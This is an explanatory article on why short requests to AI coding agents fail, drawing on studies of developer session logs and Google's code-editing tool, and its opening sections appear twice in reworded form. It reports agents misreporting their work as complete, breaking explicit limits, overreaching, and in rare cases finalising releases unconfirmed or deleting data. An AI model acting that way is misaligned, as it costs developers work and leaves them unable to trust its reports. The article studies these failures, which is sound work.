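# The gap between what developers mean and what they tell AI coding agents

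## What a coding agent is told and what it must guess

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and works through a software task over many steps. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two of the best known. Developers direct these agents in ordinary language, often in only a sentence or two, and get working code back. A request that short specifies few of the details of a program's behaviour, but the code has to settle all of them. The agent fills in the rest from the project's files where they help, and otherwise from patterns it learned in training.

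A *specification* is any statement of what a program must do, from a one-line request to a formal condition that a machine can check. The *stated requirements* are what the developer has told the agent. The *true requirements* are everything the finished work must satisfy, whether or not anyone has said it or knows it. The agent's *default* is what it does when the request leaves a choice open. The *intent gap* is the difference between what the developer wants the program to do and what the program built from the request does.

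*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues for turning intent into conditions a machine can check. It illustrates the gap with a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Both do what the request says. Language models typically write the first, so a user who wanted the second gets code that runs without errors but gives the wrong answer.

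### What happens to a request

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the software around the model, known as the harness, always sends other information along with the developer's request. It adds general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when to ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the current working directory. The model then either requests a tool call, such as listing a folder, or writes a message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message, which usually reports finished work, though Bolin notes that it may also be a question.

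So the agent can look up a good deal. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent told to fix the failing tests might run them, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. It can also read recent changes in the project's history and a context file, which holds standing instructions and is kept in the project, so a developer rarely needs to mention the programming language or the naming conventions. But the agent can't look up what a customer said on the phone last week unless somebody wrote it down. The same documentation still encourages short requests, advising developers to give direction and "then trust Claude to figure out the details".

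### Three ways a request loses information

In the simplest case, a requirement gets lost because the developer leaves it out. For example, the developer knows that deleted customers must stay in the billing records but doesn't say so, perhaps because it seems too obvious to mention. The developer would explain the requirement if the agent asked about it directly.

Ambiguity is harder for the developer to see. The requirement is in the request, but its wording can be read in more than one way. The developer normally has only one reading in mind, so rereading the request doesn't help much. A sample result is more useful, because a developer who expected 1, 2, 3, 4 will immediately notice that 1, 3, 4 looks wrong.

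The remaining case is a requirement that the developer does not know. It may depend on a law the developer has never read, or on a preference the developer forms only after seeing the first version, so the agent cannot learn it by asking the developer directly.

Some missing requirements are hard to classify as either omissions or things the developer didn't know. Programmers who write prompts often have to add what *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) calls "unknown knowns", tacit knowledge that they notice only after the model's output has violated it. I think most programmers would say these are a bit of both, since they recognise the rule on sight but could not have listed it beforehand.

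## What a coding agent is told and what it must guess

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and works through a software task over many steps. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two of the best known. Developers direct these agents in ordinary language, often in only a sentence or two, and get working code back. A request that short specifies few of the details of how the program should behave. The agent must fill in the rest, using the project's files where they help and habits acquired in training where they don't.

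A *specification* is any statement of what a program must do, from a one-line request to a formal condition a machine can check. The *stated requirements* are what the developer has told the agent. The *true requirements* are everything the finished work must satisfy, including requirements that nobody has stated or knows about. The agent's *default* is what it does when the request leaves open a choice it has to make. The *intent gap* is the difference between what the developer wants the program to do and what the program built from the request actually does.

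*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues for turning intent into conditions a machine can check. It illustrates the gap with a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Both programs satisfy the request as worded. Language models typically write the first, so a user who wanted the second gets code that runs without errors but returns the wrong list.

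### What happens to a request

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the software around the model, known as the harness, always adds context to the developer's request before sending it to the model. This context includes general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when to ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the current working directory. The model then either requests a tool call, such as listing a folder, or writes a message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message, which usually reports finished work but may be a question.

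So the agent can look up a good deal. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent told to fix the failing tests might run them, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. It can also read the project's recent changes and a context file, which contains standing instructions and is kept in the project. A developer therefore rarely needs to mention the programming language or the naming conventions. But the agent can't look up what a customer said on the phone last week unless somebody wrote it down. The same documentation still encourages short requests, advising developers to give context and direction, "then trust Claude to figure out the details".

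### Three ways a request loses information

The simplest way a requirement gets lost is that the developer leaves it out. For example, a developer knows that deleted customers must stay in the billing records but doesn't say so, perhaps because it seems too obvious. If the agent asked directly, the developer would tell it immediately.

Ambiguity is harder for the developer to see. The request states the requirement in words that have more than one reading, but the person who wrote them normally has only one in mind, so rereading the request doesn't help much. A sample result helps more, because someone who expected 1, 3, 4 will immediately notice that 1, 2, 3, 4 is wrong.

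Some requirements are unknown even to the developer, so the agent cannot learn them by asking. A requirement may depend on a regulation the developer has never read, or on a preference the developer forms only after seeing the first version.

Programmers often have to correct unintended output by adding to the prompt tacit knowledge that *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) calls "unknown knowns". They recognise such a requirement when they see it but might never have listed it beforehand, so it falls somewhere between one they left out and one they didn't know.

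Leaving something unsaid is not always a loss. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026), a paper on the limits of natural language as a replacement for formal languages, distinguishes between details left out because context should supply them and details left out because the speaker doesn't care. Someone who asks for "professional styling" has standards in mind and expects the listener to infer them, so a wrong inference is a failure. Someone who asks for any reasonable colour scheme will accept many results. Delegation lies in between. A manager who tells an engineer to handle the deployment has formed no view on the details and adopts the engineer's judgment, but would still object to some choices.

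### Twenty-four programs from one sentence

Suppose a developer types "remove duplicate customers from the list", and the request leaves four choices open for the agent to guess.

| Open choice | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What makes two records duplicates | Same e-mail address, or same name and postal address |
| Which record survives | The oldest, the newest, or the most complete |
| Upper and lower case | "Ann" and "ANN" match, or they don't |
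| Order of the remaining records | As before, or any order |

The options combine into 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 different programs, all of which remove duplicate customers. Information theory measures missing information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If all 24 programs are equally likely to be what the developer wants, the request leaves out log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits. An agent picking at random would choose the right one about 4% of the time.

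(The table is itself incomplete. Lahiri's other reading, on which every record with a duplicate disappears, adds a fourth answer to the question of which record survives. That makes 32 programs and exactly 5 bits.)

The agent needs less information when the developer is indifferent to some of the choices. If the developer doesn't care about letter case or order, four of the 24 programs are equally good, and the agent lacks only log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Shared expectations reduce the missing information much further. Suppose nine developers in ten want the original order, and the agent keeps it by default. A developer who states that preference conveys only −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The tenth developer, who wants something else, would convey −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits, by saying so. If none of the ten mentions order, only the tenth gets the wrong program.

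A brief instruction does harm only when the agent fills the gaps with defaults that don't match what the developer wants. The risk of a mismatch grows with the number of defaults, even when each one is good. If each of the four choices has a default that suits 90% of developers, and the choices are independent, all four defaults suit only about 66% of developers (0.9⁴).

A mismatch is also hard to detect. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had three models repeatedly write programs from the same description, then grouped the programs by how they behaved on test inputs. Programs written from a vague description often all behaved the same way, so several existing tools that treat varied behavior as a sign of vagueness would miss these cases. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs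 returned the largest number every time, but the task's tests expected the largest integer.

Richter and Papadakis call this settling on one reading "semantic collapse". It is benign if the reading is the intended one and detrimental otherwise, and the two can't be told apart without an independent record of the intention. Detrimental collapse affected roughly 3%, 11% and 32% of tasks in three standard benchmarks whose descriptions researchers had generally assumed were clear. The 32% comes from LiveCodeBench, a set of hard contest problems, where a consistent wrong answer may sometimes reflect an inability to solve the problem rather than a misreading. The more telling result is from MBPP, a set of beginners' exercises, where the rate rose from about a tenth to over half on deliberately degraded descriptions.

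### Common ground

People often leave things out of what they tell each other and are usually understood anyway. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the standard account of how this works. Two people in conversation rely on *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they take each other to share, and they don't need to say what is already in it. They keep it current through a process called grounding, in which the speaker presents an utterance and the listener gives evidence of having understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers the question only after he says "yeah". Listeners also give positive evidence of understanding by nodding, saying "uh huh" or giving a reply that fits.

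Clark and Brennan hold that people minimise the combined work of speaker and listener, so speakers often do better to offer a rough phrase and let the listener query it. By that rule, a terse request to a colleague is sensible, because the colleague will frown or ask which customers the speaker means.

A developer's first real evidence that a coding agent understood a request is often the finished change, and the developer has to read the code to find it. A fluent closing message, like an "uh huh" in conversation, doesn't show whether the agent interpreted the request correctly. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes experiments going back to the 1960s in which pairs of people working on a task together developed their own ways of referring to its parts and became more efficient. But a new Claude Code session carries over only what is in the context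 file or the agent's saved notes, so the agent may not understand shorthand from an earlier session.

### A compiler stops, an agent carries on

An agent that receives an incomplete request usually fills in what is missing, often without comment. By contrast, a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, prints an error and produces nothing if the code calls a function that nobody has defined.

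Vendors have partly chosen this behaviour. The standing instructions in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* tell the agent to make reasonable assumptions about missing details and not to end its turn "with clarifications unless truly blocked", though the guide acknowledges that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. For ambiguous tasks, OpenAI also recommends a Plan mode, in which Codex can ask questions before it writes any code. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns developers that GPT-6.2 Astra may do the opposite, and propose a step and wait when the user's intent is unclear. It suggests a prompt that tells the model to make reversible assumptions, state them and continue.

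*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often agents ask clarifying questions. It used 69 operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, and varied only the instruction, which had 32 versions per task. Some versions named the exact object to act on, and others used phrases like "the old one" that fitted several candidates. Across five combinations of model and harness, the share of runs that ended in a clarifying question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. One model asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's harness and in 10.5% under another, so the harness also affects how often an agent asks.

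When the agents acted, 55.8% to 67.8% of those runs touched the wrong object or did more than the task needed. The missing name caused most of these errors. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% with a uniquely named target to 8.6% with the vaguest reference. Instructions that signalled a shared or production system, where mistakes spread and nobody can undo them, barely changed how often the agents went ahead (64.0% of runs versus 65.5%). Ji and colleagues switched off the step in which a person confirms each action, so these figures describe unattended agents, not everyday supervised use.

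### Is natural language to blame?

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note from the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against the idea that people would find computers easier to use if they could instruct them in their native tongue. He granted that the machine would take over some of the work, but communicating across an interface is work too, and a badly chosen interface can add to the burden on both sides. He thought formal notation helps because legitimate statements in it need to satisfy only a few simple rules, which exclude a great deal of nonsense. High-level programming languages had already made many silly mistakes produce error messages instead of wrong answers. In his view, ordinary language feels natural because we can so easily use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

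Wagner and colleagues offer a present-day version with some mathematics. Let σ be the number of bits a description must convey for the result to be acceptable. Prose takes at least σ + Δ bits, where Δ is the overhead of using a general-purpose language for a specialised subject. A formal text, such as code, takes H + R bits however few of the details matter, where H is the information needed to single out one exact output and R is the notation's own redundancy. Prose therefore suits loose tasks, but it becomes longer than formal text when a task is exacting enough that σ exceeds H + R − Δ. Since σ can't exceed H, this happens only if the notation's redundancy is smaller than the overhead of prose.

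Studies of users give this side some support. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes forming an intent from finding words that the system will turn into the right program, and treats finding the words as a difficulty of its own. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) likewise concludes that natural language may replace the obstacle of syntax with that of learning which wording works.

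But the duplicate customers show a limit of Dijkstra's argument. A programmer who writes the comparison by hand must name the fields to compare, so the notation forces a decision, but the programmer may not notice it or may choose wrongly. A compiler would accept all 24 programs. Programmers also can't express a requirement they have never thought of, whatever notation they use.

On the rival view, software projects had an intent gap long before prompts existed, because requirements are hard to know and hard to agree on. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) cites decades of research that traces failures and maintenance costs to defects in the requirements. On this account, prompting removes the intermediate steps where people used to clarify ambiguities and negotiate assumptions. Lahiri agrees that the gap is old and says AI widens it, because agents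 write code faster than people can review it and the code looks right even when it is wrong.

If ordinary language causes the gap, restating the same facts in a stricter form should produce better programs. If the gap comes from what nobody has said or decided, stricter wording should help little, and adding facts should help even in plain English. If the main cause is the loss of conversation, an agent that asks good questions should recover much of the missing information without any change in the language.

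## What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions with coding agents

Some developers publish logs of their sessions with coding agents alongside their code, so researchers can see where real requests go wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 of these sessions from 1,639 repositories. A session is one continuous exchange of messages and actions between a developer and an agent, and a repository is a project's code and its history of changes.

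The study counts a misalignment only when the developer sent a message correcting or rejecting what the agent had done. It does not count problems that developers fixed by hand without telling the agent.

Most of the logs (14,789 sessions, from September 2024 to April 2026) come from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories to files. The other 5,785 come from the dataset described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The developers in that dataset had installed Entire.io, which records sessions and links them to the code the developer eventually saved. About 12,200 of the 20,574 sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, where the agent works beside the developer's open files, and the other 8,300 or so on the command line, mostly with Claude Code.

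### How a model found the episodes

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only given an instruction in the third. For every breakdown, it wrote a short record of what the developer wanted, what the agent did instead and how the developer objected, with supporting quotations. Its input included the developer's messages in full but only the beginning and end of very long agent messages.

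This first pass produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong. The model sometimes flagged behaviour as poor when the developer hadn't complained, or recorded a step as skipped only because the log didn't show it. Tang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 check each record against the quotations in it. This second pass kept 16,118 episodes, or 53.9%.

Two researchers then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. They also checked 30 sessions for missed episodes and gave an average score of 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that the model had found every episode.

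The strict second pass seems justified. When the researchers removed its detailed list of reasons for rejection, the model kept far more records, but 27 of the 30 new ones they inspected were false. The results also don't depend much on which model is used. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the procedure on 500 sessions, it found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, and the mix of forms was similar.

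### Seven forms of misalignment

Two researchers drew up a list of forms from a sample of episodes and revised it over three rounds. GPT-5.4 then used the list to classify all 16,118 episodes. About 30% of episodes have more than one form, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Example | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | Turned a minimal change to one database column into a full migration workflow | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
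| Misread the developer's intent | Built infinite scroll when asked for pagination | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | Declared ten out of ten tasks complete when a database column was missing | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | Added a test that expected the year 1961 where the program returned 1936 | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | Blamed an outdated configuration for errors in the code itself | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
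| Did more than the developer asked | Changed the layout of a presentation when asked why one slide was landscape | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Issued a malformed command | Joined commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell rejects | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Misread intent is the form closest to the gap between what developers mean and what they tell agents. In 44.10% of these episodes, the misreading was attributed to an underspecified instruction, one that left an important choice open. The agent typically made a plausible choice, but not the one the developer wanted.

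A developer working on a page of trending memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed, then built a page that loads more memes as the user scrolls, and called it pagination. The developer had expected separate pages and asked how to get to the next one. The agent replied that there was no need to navigate manually. Either a question from the agent about page buttons or a slightly longer request from the developer would have prevented the confusion.

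Of the overreach episodes, in which the agent did more than the developer asked, 39.29% also carry the misread-intent label. The slide in the table is one example. The developer asked only why the slide was in landscape, but the agent took the question as a complaint and switched the document to a squarer format. The developer actually wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape.

### How much of the trouble came from the request

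Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 assign each episode a cause, or occasionally two.

| Cause | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% | 29.96% | 48.50% |
| The log doesn't show the cause | 26.85% | 28.97% | 22.94% |
| The instruction was underspecified | 15.36% | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.11% | 11.94% | 9.58% |
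| The agent knowingly exceeded the request | 9.47% | 10.65% | 7.29% |
| The agent lost track of earlier context | 4.30% | 4.37% | 4.18% |
| The agent's default overrode a stated preference | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

Of the episodes with an identifiable cause, about 50% happened because the agent failed to follow clear instructions, and about 21% because the instructions were underspecified. A more detailed request would not obviously have helped when the agent failed to follow clear instructions, since the developer had already stated the requirement that it broke.

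There are enough unexplained episodes that they could change the ranking, but underspecification would be as common a cause as instruction-following failures only if it explained nearly four in five of them. That seems unlikely, because causes are most often unexplained when the agent wrote faulty code or misreported its work. About half of the episodes in each of those two categories have no identifiable cause, often because the explanation lies in project files or program behaviour that the log doesn't include.

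A more serious problem is that causes are hard to label. The two human annotators agreed on 65% of the cause labels, compared with 93% of the labels for who fixed the problem. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on 60% of causes. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 about causes separately from the other questions, its answers matched its original ones only 61% of the time. The figures are given to two decimal places but are much less exact than that, though the gap between 36% and 15% is wide.

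The published examples show why annotators might disagree. In one, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords. The agent changed the cloud configuration, which replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing data, and its later changes would have deleted the accounts again. This is labeled a failure to follow a clear instruction, but the researchers write that the agent "should have" inferred the constraint once the data loss became visible. The record includes no earlier instruction to keep the accounts, presumably because no developer would think to give one. The first deletion therefore looks like a violation of an unstated requirement, and only the later attempts ignored something the developer had made plain.

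The pagination case has the opposite problem. The annotation attributes the mistake to the request, but pagination ordinarily means separate pages, and web designers usually treat infinite scroll as the alternative. Arguably, the developer was clear enough and the agent got it wrong. Cases like these could raise or lower the totals.

### What the episodes cost and who fixed them

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust by having to read a wrong answer, explain the request again or recheck work that the agent had called finished. Another 8.44% caused damage to the project that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build.

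Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In several, the agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by finalising a release without confirmation or by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. Five of the 11 affected systems outside the project, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed cases.

These figures come from sessions in which a developer was watching the agent. Tang and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence that the agents are safe, since developers often caught mistakes before they spread. An unattended agent making the same mistakes could do more harm.

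Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) have a visible resolution in the logs. Of those, 91.49% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer pushed back. Developers took over the work themselves in 5.52%, and agents corrected themselves without a prompt in 2.99%.

Much of the first number results from how the study defines an episode, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that agents rarely notice their own mistakes. An episode normally enters the data because a developer objected, so if an agent misread a request but fixed the code before the developer saw it, the mistake wouldn't be counted. The exception is malformed commands, where an error message usually reveals the mistake at once. Agents corrected 20.21% of the visibly resolved episodes of that form by themselves.

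Problems also tend to recur in the same project. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in that repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. This may be because new sessions don't carry over earlier corrections, but it could also be because some projects are harder and some developers complain more.

### Editors and the command line

Developers objected more often to agents in editors (0.132 episodes per developer message) than to agents on the command line (0.051). Command-line sessions were longer, with a median of five developer messages compared with three in editors.

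The types of problems also differed between the command line and editors. Nearly half of the command-line episodes involved a broken constraint, compared with about a third in editors. Faulty code made up 22.89% of editor episodes but only 8.49% on the command line. Underspecified instructions were also a more common cause in editors, at 17.65% compared with 11.15% on the command line.

This fits how developers tend to use editor and command-line agents. In an editor, they work closely with the agent on small pieces of code and react to each one. On the command line, they more often hand over a larger task, with rules that the agent has to follow over a long session. The command-line agent also has more ways to affect things beyond the code, such as deploying a website or changing the project's history. Of the damage in command-line episodes, 7.82% reached external systems, compared with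 1.60% in editor episodes.

The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, and most of the command-line sessions came from SWE-chat, which contains no editor sessions. To rule out a difference between the datasets as the cause, Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison within the SpecStory logs alone. Broken constraints were still more common on the command line than in editors (44.75% versus 32.26%), and faulty code was still less common (11.65% versus 22.89%). The gaps were smaller, though, so some of the original difference probably came from combining the datasets.

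### Fewer objections, more of them about broken rules

Episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The fitted decline is 0.000264 per day, or roughly 12 fewer episodes per hundred messages over the 15 months. Better models may have contributed, but the overall rate would have fallen somewhat even if no agent had improved, because command-line sessions became more common later in the period and have less than half as many episodes per message.

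Broken constraints and false reports of success made up a growing share of the episodes, while the share involving faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach shrank. The total number of episodes was falling, so the growing share of broken constraints doesn't mean that agents broke more rules than before.

The increase in broken constraints is better supported than the increase in false reports, because it appears in both the editor and command-line data when each is analyzed separately. The increase in false reports is statistically significant only when the editor and command-line data are combined. Command-line episodes involve false reports more often, so part of that increase may reflect the move to the command line. Misread intent fell as a share of the combined data but shows no significant trend within either setting.

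Tang and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible. Model developers can reward working code by running tests, but it is harder to measure whether an agent respected a user's instructions or described its work honestly. The logs are consistent with this explanation but can't be used to test it, because they don't record how the models were trained.

### How much agent code developers keep

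The SWE-chat dataset provides another way to measure the gap because it records which lines of the saved code came from the agent and which from the developer. Its first release, in April 2026, contained almost 6,000 sessions from more than 200 repositories. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept only 44.3% of the agents' code in their commits, the versions saved to the project's history, and deleted most of the rest.

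By September 2026 the dataset had more than three times as many sessions, from 707 repositories, and the survival figure had risen to 59.4%. Agents may have become better at producing code that developers want. The mix of agents also changed, with Claude Code's share of sessions falling from 85% to 68.8%, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Discarded code is an imperfect sign of a misunderstanding. A developer may ask for a temporary script to find a bug, then delete it as planned. Developers may also keep code that isn't what they wanted. In the April data, code survived more often when the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code (59.0%) than when developer and agent both contributed (38.2%). Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean better code or less careful checking.

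Interruptions are more direct evidence of dissatisfaction. In the April data, developers interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, where a turn is one developer message and the agent's response. They pushed back after another 39%. Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only 1.4% of turns in April.

Developers often interrupt just as the agent finishes planning. That step accounts for only 0.1% of the agents' tool calls, but it immediately preceded 14.7% of interruptions. A plan evidently lets some developers notice a mismatch before the agent has changed any code. Other interruptions have nothing to do with vague requests. One developer asked the agent to update a README file, the page that introduces a project, and the agent began running installation commands. The developer stopped it and resent the same request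 word for word.

The two studies report very different rates of pushback, partly in the same sessions, because they count different things. Tang and colleagues combine related complaints into one episode and keep only those where something materially held the developer up. They find about five episodes per hundred messages on the command line. Baumann and colleagues label every message separately and find pushback in around 40% of turns. Their definition includes a developer who adds missing information or changes direction ("actually, let's do X instead"). They used a small, cheap model for the labelling, which agreed with human judgments on 79% of test messages about whether there was any pushback at all.

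Some pushback expresses wishes that the developer formed only after seeing the result, so a pushback rate of 40% doesn't mean that agents get two requests in five wrong. An earlier study of 11,579 editor sessions, by several of the same researchers, found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start.

### Problems nobody objected to

Both studies miss failures that left no trace in the conversation. In SWE-chat, a session becomes public only if the developer commits something from it, so the dataset probably lacks sessions where the developer threw everything away because the result was so bad.

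In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 ordinary chatbot conversations and found that when something went wrong, users gave no overt sign of it 79% of the time. Failures may be more visible in coding, because a crash is harder to overlook than a mediocre paragraph. Visibility also depends on the user. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least experienced users, but only 22.1% among highly fluent ones, who push back more.

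Developers who install a logging tool and publish their sessions probably communicate with agents more fluently than most, which should make the logs more complete but also makes them less typical. The sample contains early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions in the September release of SWE-chat come from Entire.io's own repository. A company's private code may depend on many more unwritten rules, and its employees may object less often or less clearly.

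Developers' silence also affects the ranking of causes. An agent that ignores an explicit instruction is likely to provoke a complaint, because the developer knows what it should have done. A developer may not notice a bad guess about something the request never mentioned, or may fix it without comment. Underspecification would be as common a cause as failure to follow instructions if developers voiced objections to ignored instructions about 2.4 times as readily as to bad guesses, and the logs can't rule that out.

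There is some evidence that omissions are much more common than the complaints suggest. In a separate analysis of 100 SWE-chat sessions, *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 56% of first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. This doesn't conflict with the 15.36%, which counts the causes of episodes that developers objected to, not incomplete instructions. An agent may fill a gap correctly, or the developer may supply the missing requirement in the next message before anything goes wrong.

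## What one-sentence edit requests at Google left out

Public session logs show what developers complained about, but readers have to infer what the developers wanted. Researchers at Google had better evidence for one of the company's own tools, because they could look up the code that the developer eventually wrote. In *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025) used that code to work out which details would have made failed requests succeed. The study appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026, retitled *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice*.

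Transform Code is a tool in Google's internal code editor. A developer selects some lines, opens a small window and types an instruction, such as "add tests" or "fix". A language model proposes an edit, and the editor shows which lines it would add and remove. The developer can accept the edit, discard it or try again.

A typical prompt is a single sentence of around 15 words or fewer. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 37 characters, or about six words. Developers accepted 68% of the suggestions, so very short prompts often worked. The selected lines carry part of the meaning. If a developer highlights a loop and types "simplify this", the selection shows that "this" refers to the loop.

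People outside Google write similar requests. For *EDIT-Bench*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected edit requests from 458 users of a free editor extension and found them much more informal and less well specified than the instructions that researchers write for benchmarks. One user wrote "do not use R style, use python style". Others pasted in only an error message. Models' success rates changed by up to 11% depending on how much context they received, such as the highlighted code and the cursor position.

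### After a failed edit

Nam and colleagues analysed logs from January 27 to February 23, 2025. They included only developers who had used Transform Code at least 24 times (the median) that month, to exclude people just trying it out with prompts like "hi". They counted an action as a response to an edit only if it came within ten minutes and in the same part of the code.

| Next action | After rejecting an edit | After accepting an edit |
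|---|---|---|
| Typing | 33.5% | 28.7% |
| Another request to Transform Code | 24.3% | 11.9% |
| Deleting | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Pasting | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Cutting | 3.1% | 5.1% |

After rejecting an edit, developers most often started typing, presumably to make the change themselves. In almost a quarter of cases they asked Transform Code again, and 22.2% then made yet another request. Acceptance didn't always mean the edit was right. After accepting one, developers most often deleted something, though some of that deletion was probably ordinary editing.

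Roughly 7% of about 100,000 requests repeated the previous prompt word for word, within ten minutes and within three lines of where the developer had made the previous request. In one rare case, a developer sent the same prompt up to 13 times.

Nam and colleagues also compared about 108,000 pairs of consecutive prompts from the same part of the code, and about 22,000 of these pairs (20%) were identical. Many of the others were not retries of a failed edit. For example, a developer may ask for a new name and then for a null check on the same line. The researchers read about 130 pairs and found that in around half, the two prompts were for different tasks. If that proportion holds for all the pairs with different wording, roughly a third of second attempts at the same task repeated the first prompt exactly. When developers did change a prompt, they usually changed only a few characters.

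### Why repeat a prompt that failed?

Google advised developers, in its documentation and in the tool's interface, to give specific details and context, but few added them on a second attempt. Nam and colleagues suggest an "economics of prompting", in which developers weigh the effort of writing a better prompt against the likely benefit.

Repeating a prompt in Transform Code takes one click, and Tabachnyk and colleagues report that the tool responds in less than a second on average. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a second attempt may succeed by luck.

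Suppose a retry takes five seconds, including a glance at the result, while rewriting the prompt takes 30 seconds and works 60% of the time. Rewriting then takes an average of 50 seconds per success (30 ÷ 0.6). Retrying is faster if it works more than 10% of the time, because 5 ÷ 0.1 is also 50. A developer who retries once or twice may therefore be acting sensibly.

Retrying the same request saves time only if the model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Richter and Papadakis found that programs written from a vague description often all behave the same way. If the model consistently interprets "simplify" in a way the developer didn't mean, repeating the request will probably produce the same mistake. The developer should suspect this after several failures, so 13 identical attempts are hard to justify as a way to save time.

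Other people do add detail. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming* (2026) describes students who solved programming exercises by prompting a model. When the first prompt failed, they most often reported clarifying what they wanted or specifying it more fully. The researchers found only one case of resubmitting the same prompt, which they called "gambling", and that student had learned something from seeing how much the code varied. These are the students' own accounts, and writing a good prompt was the point of the exercise. Google's developers just wanted the code changed and could easily make the change themselves.

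Some developers may not know what to add. A short prompt already seems complete to the person who wrote it, and the rejected edit may not show which detail was missing. Text can also be the wrong medium. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) describes the founder of a company that makes software for sketching screen layouts, who sent six text-only prompts without getting the interface he wanted. After he attached a sketch, he got a satisfactory result within two attempts. According to Sato, a useful correction includes a condition for checking the next output, and a report that something is broken does not. Repeating a prompt doesn't add such a condition either.

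A repeated request doesn't always mean the first one failed. Chi and colleagues noticed that their users sometimes tried similar prompts on the same code to compare different models' edits. A Google developer might also send "add a test" twice because the function needs two tests. The 7% is therefore only a rough measure of failed requests, so Nam and colleagues checked individual cases by hand before drawing conclusions about what was missing from the requests.

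### Working backwards from the finished code

To find out what a failed prompt lacked, Nam and colleagues asked what the developer could have written instead. Their method had four steps.

1. **Find failed requests.** They collected 52 cases in which a developer had rejected an edit and submitted the one they wanted. They found more candidates in the logs by looking for identical repeated prompts.
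2. **Recover the wanted edit.** For the cases from the logs, they took the code as it stood 30 minutes later, assuming that the developer had finished the change by then. Automatic filters left 496 candidates. Two researchers read these and removed any that included unrelated changes, which left 107.
3. **Write a better prompt.** They gave a language model, Gemini, the original prompt, the surrounding code, the rejected edit and the wanted edit. Gemini explained what the prompt had left out and wrote an improved version.
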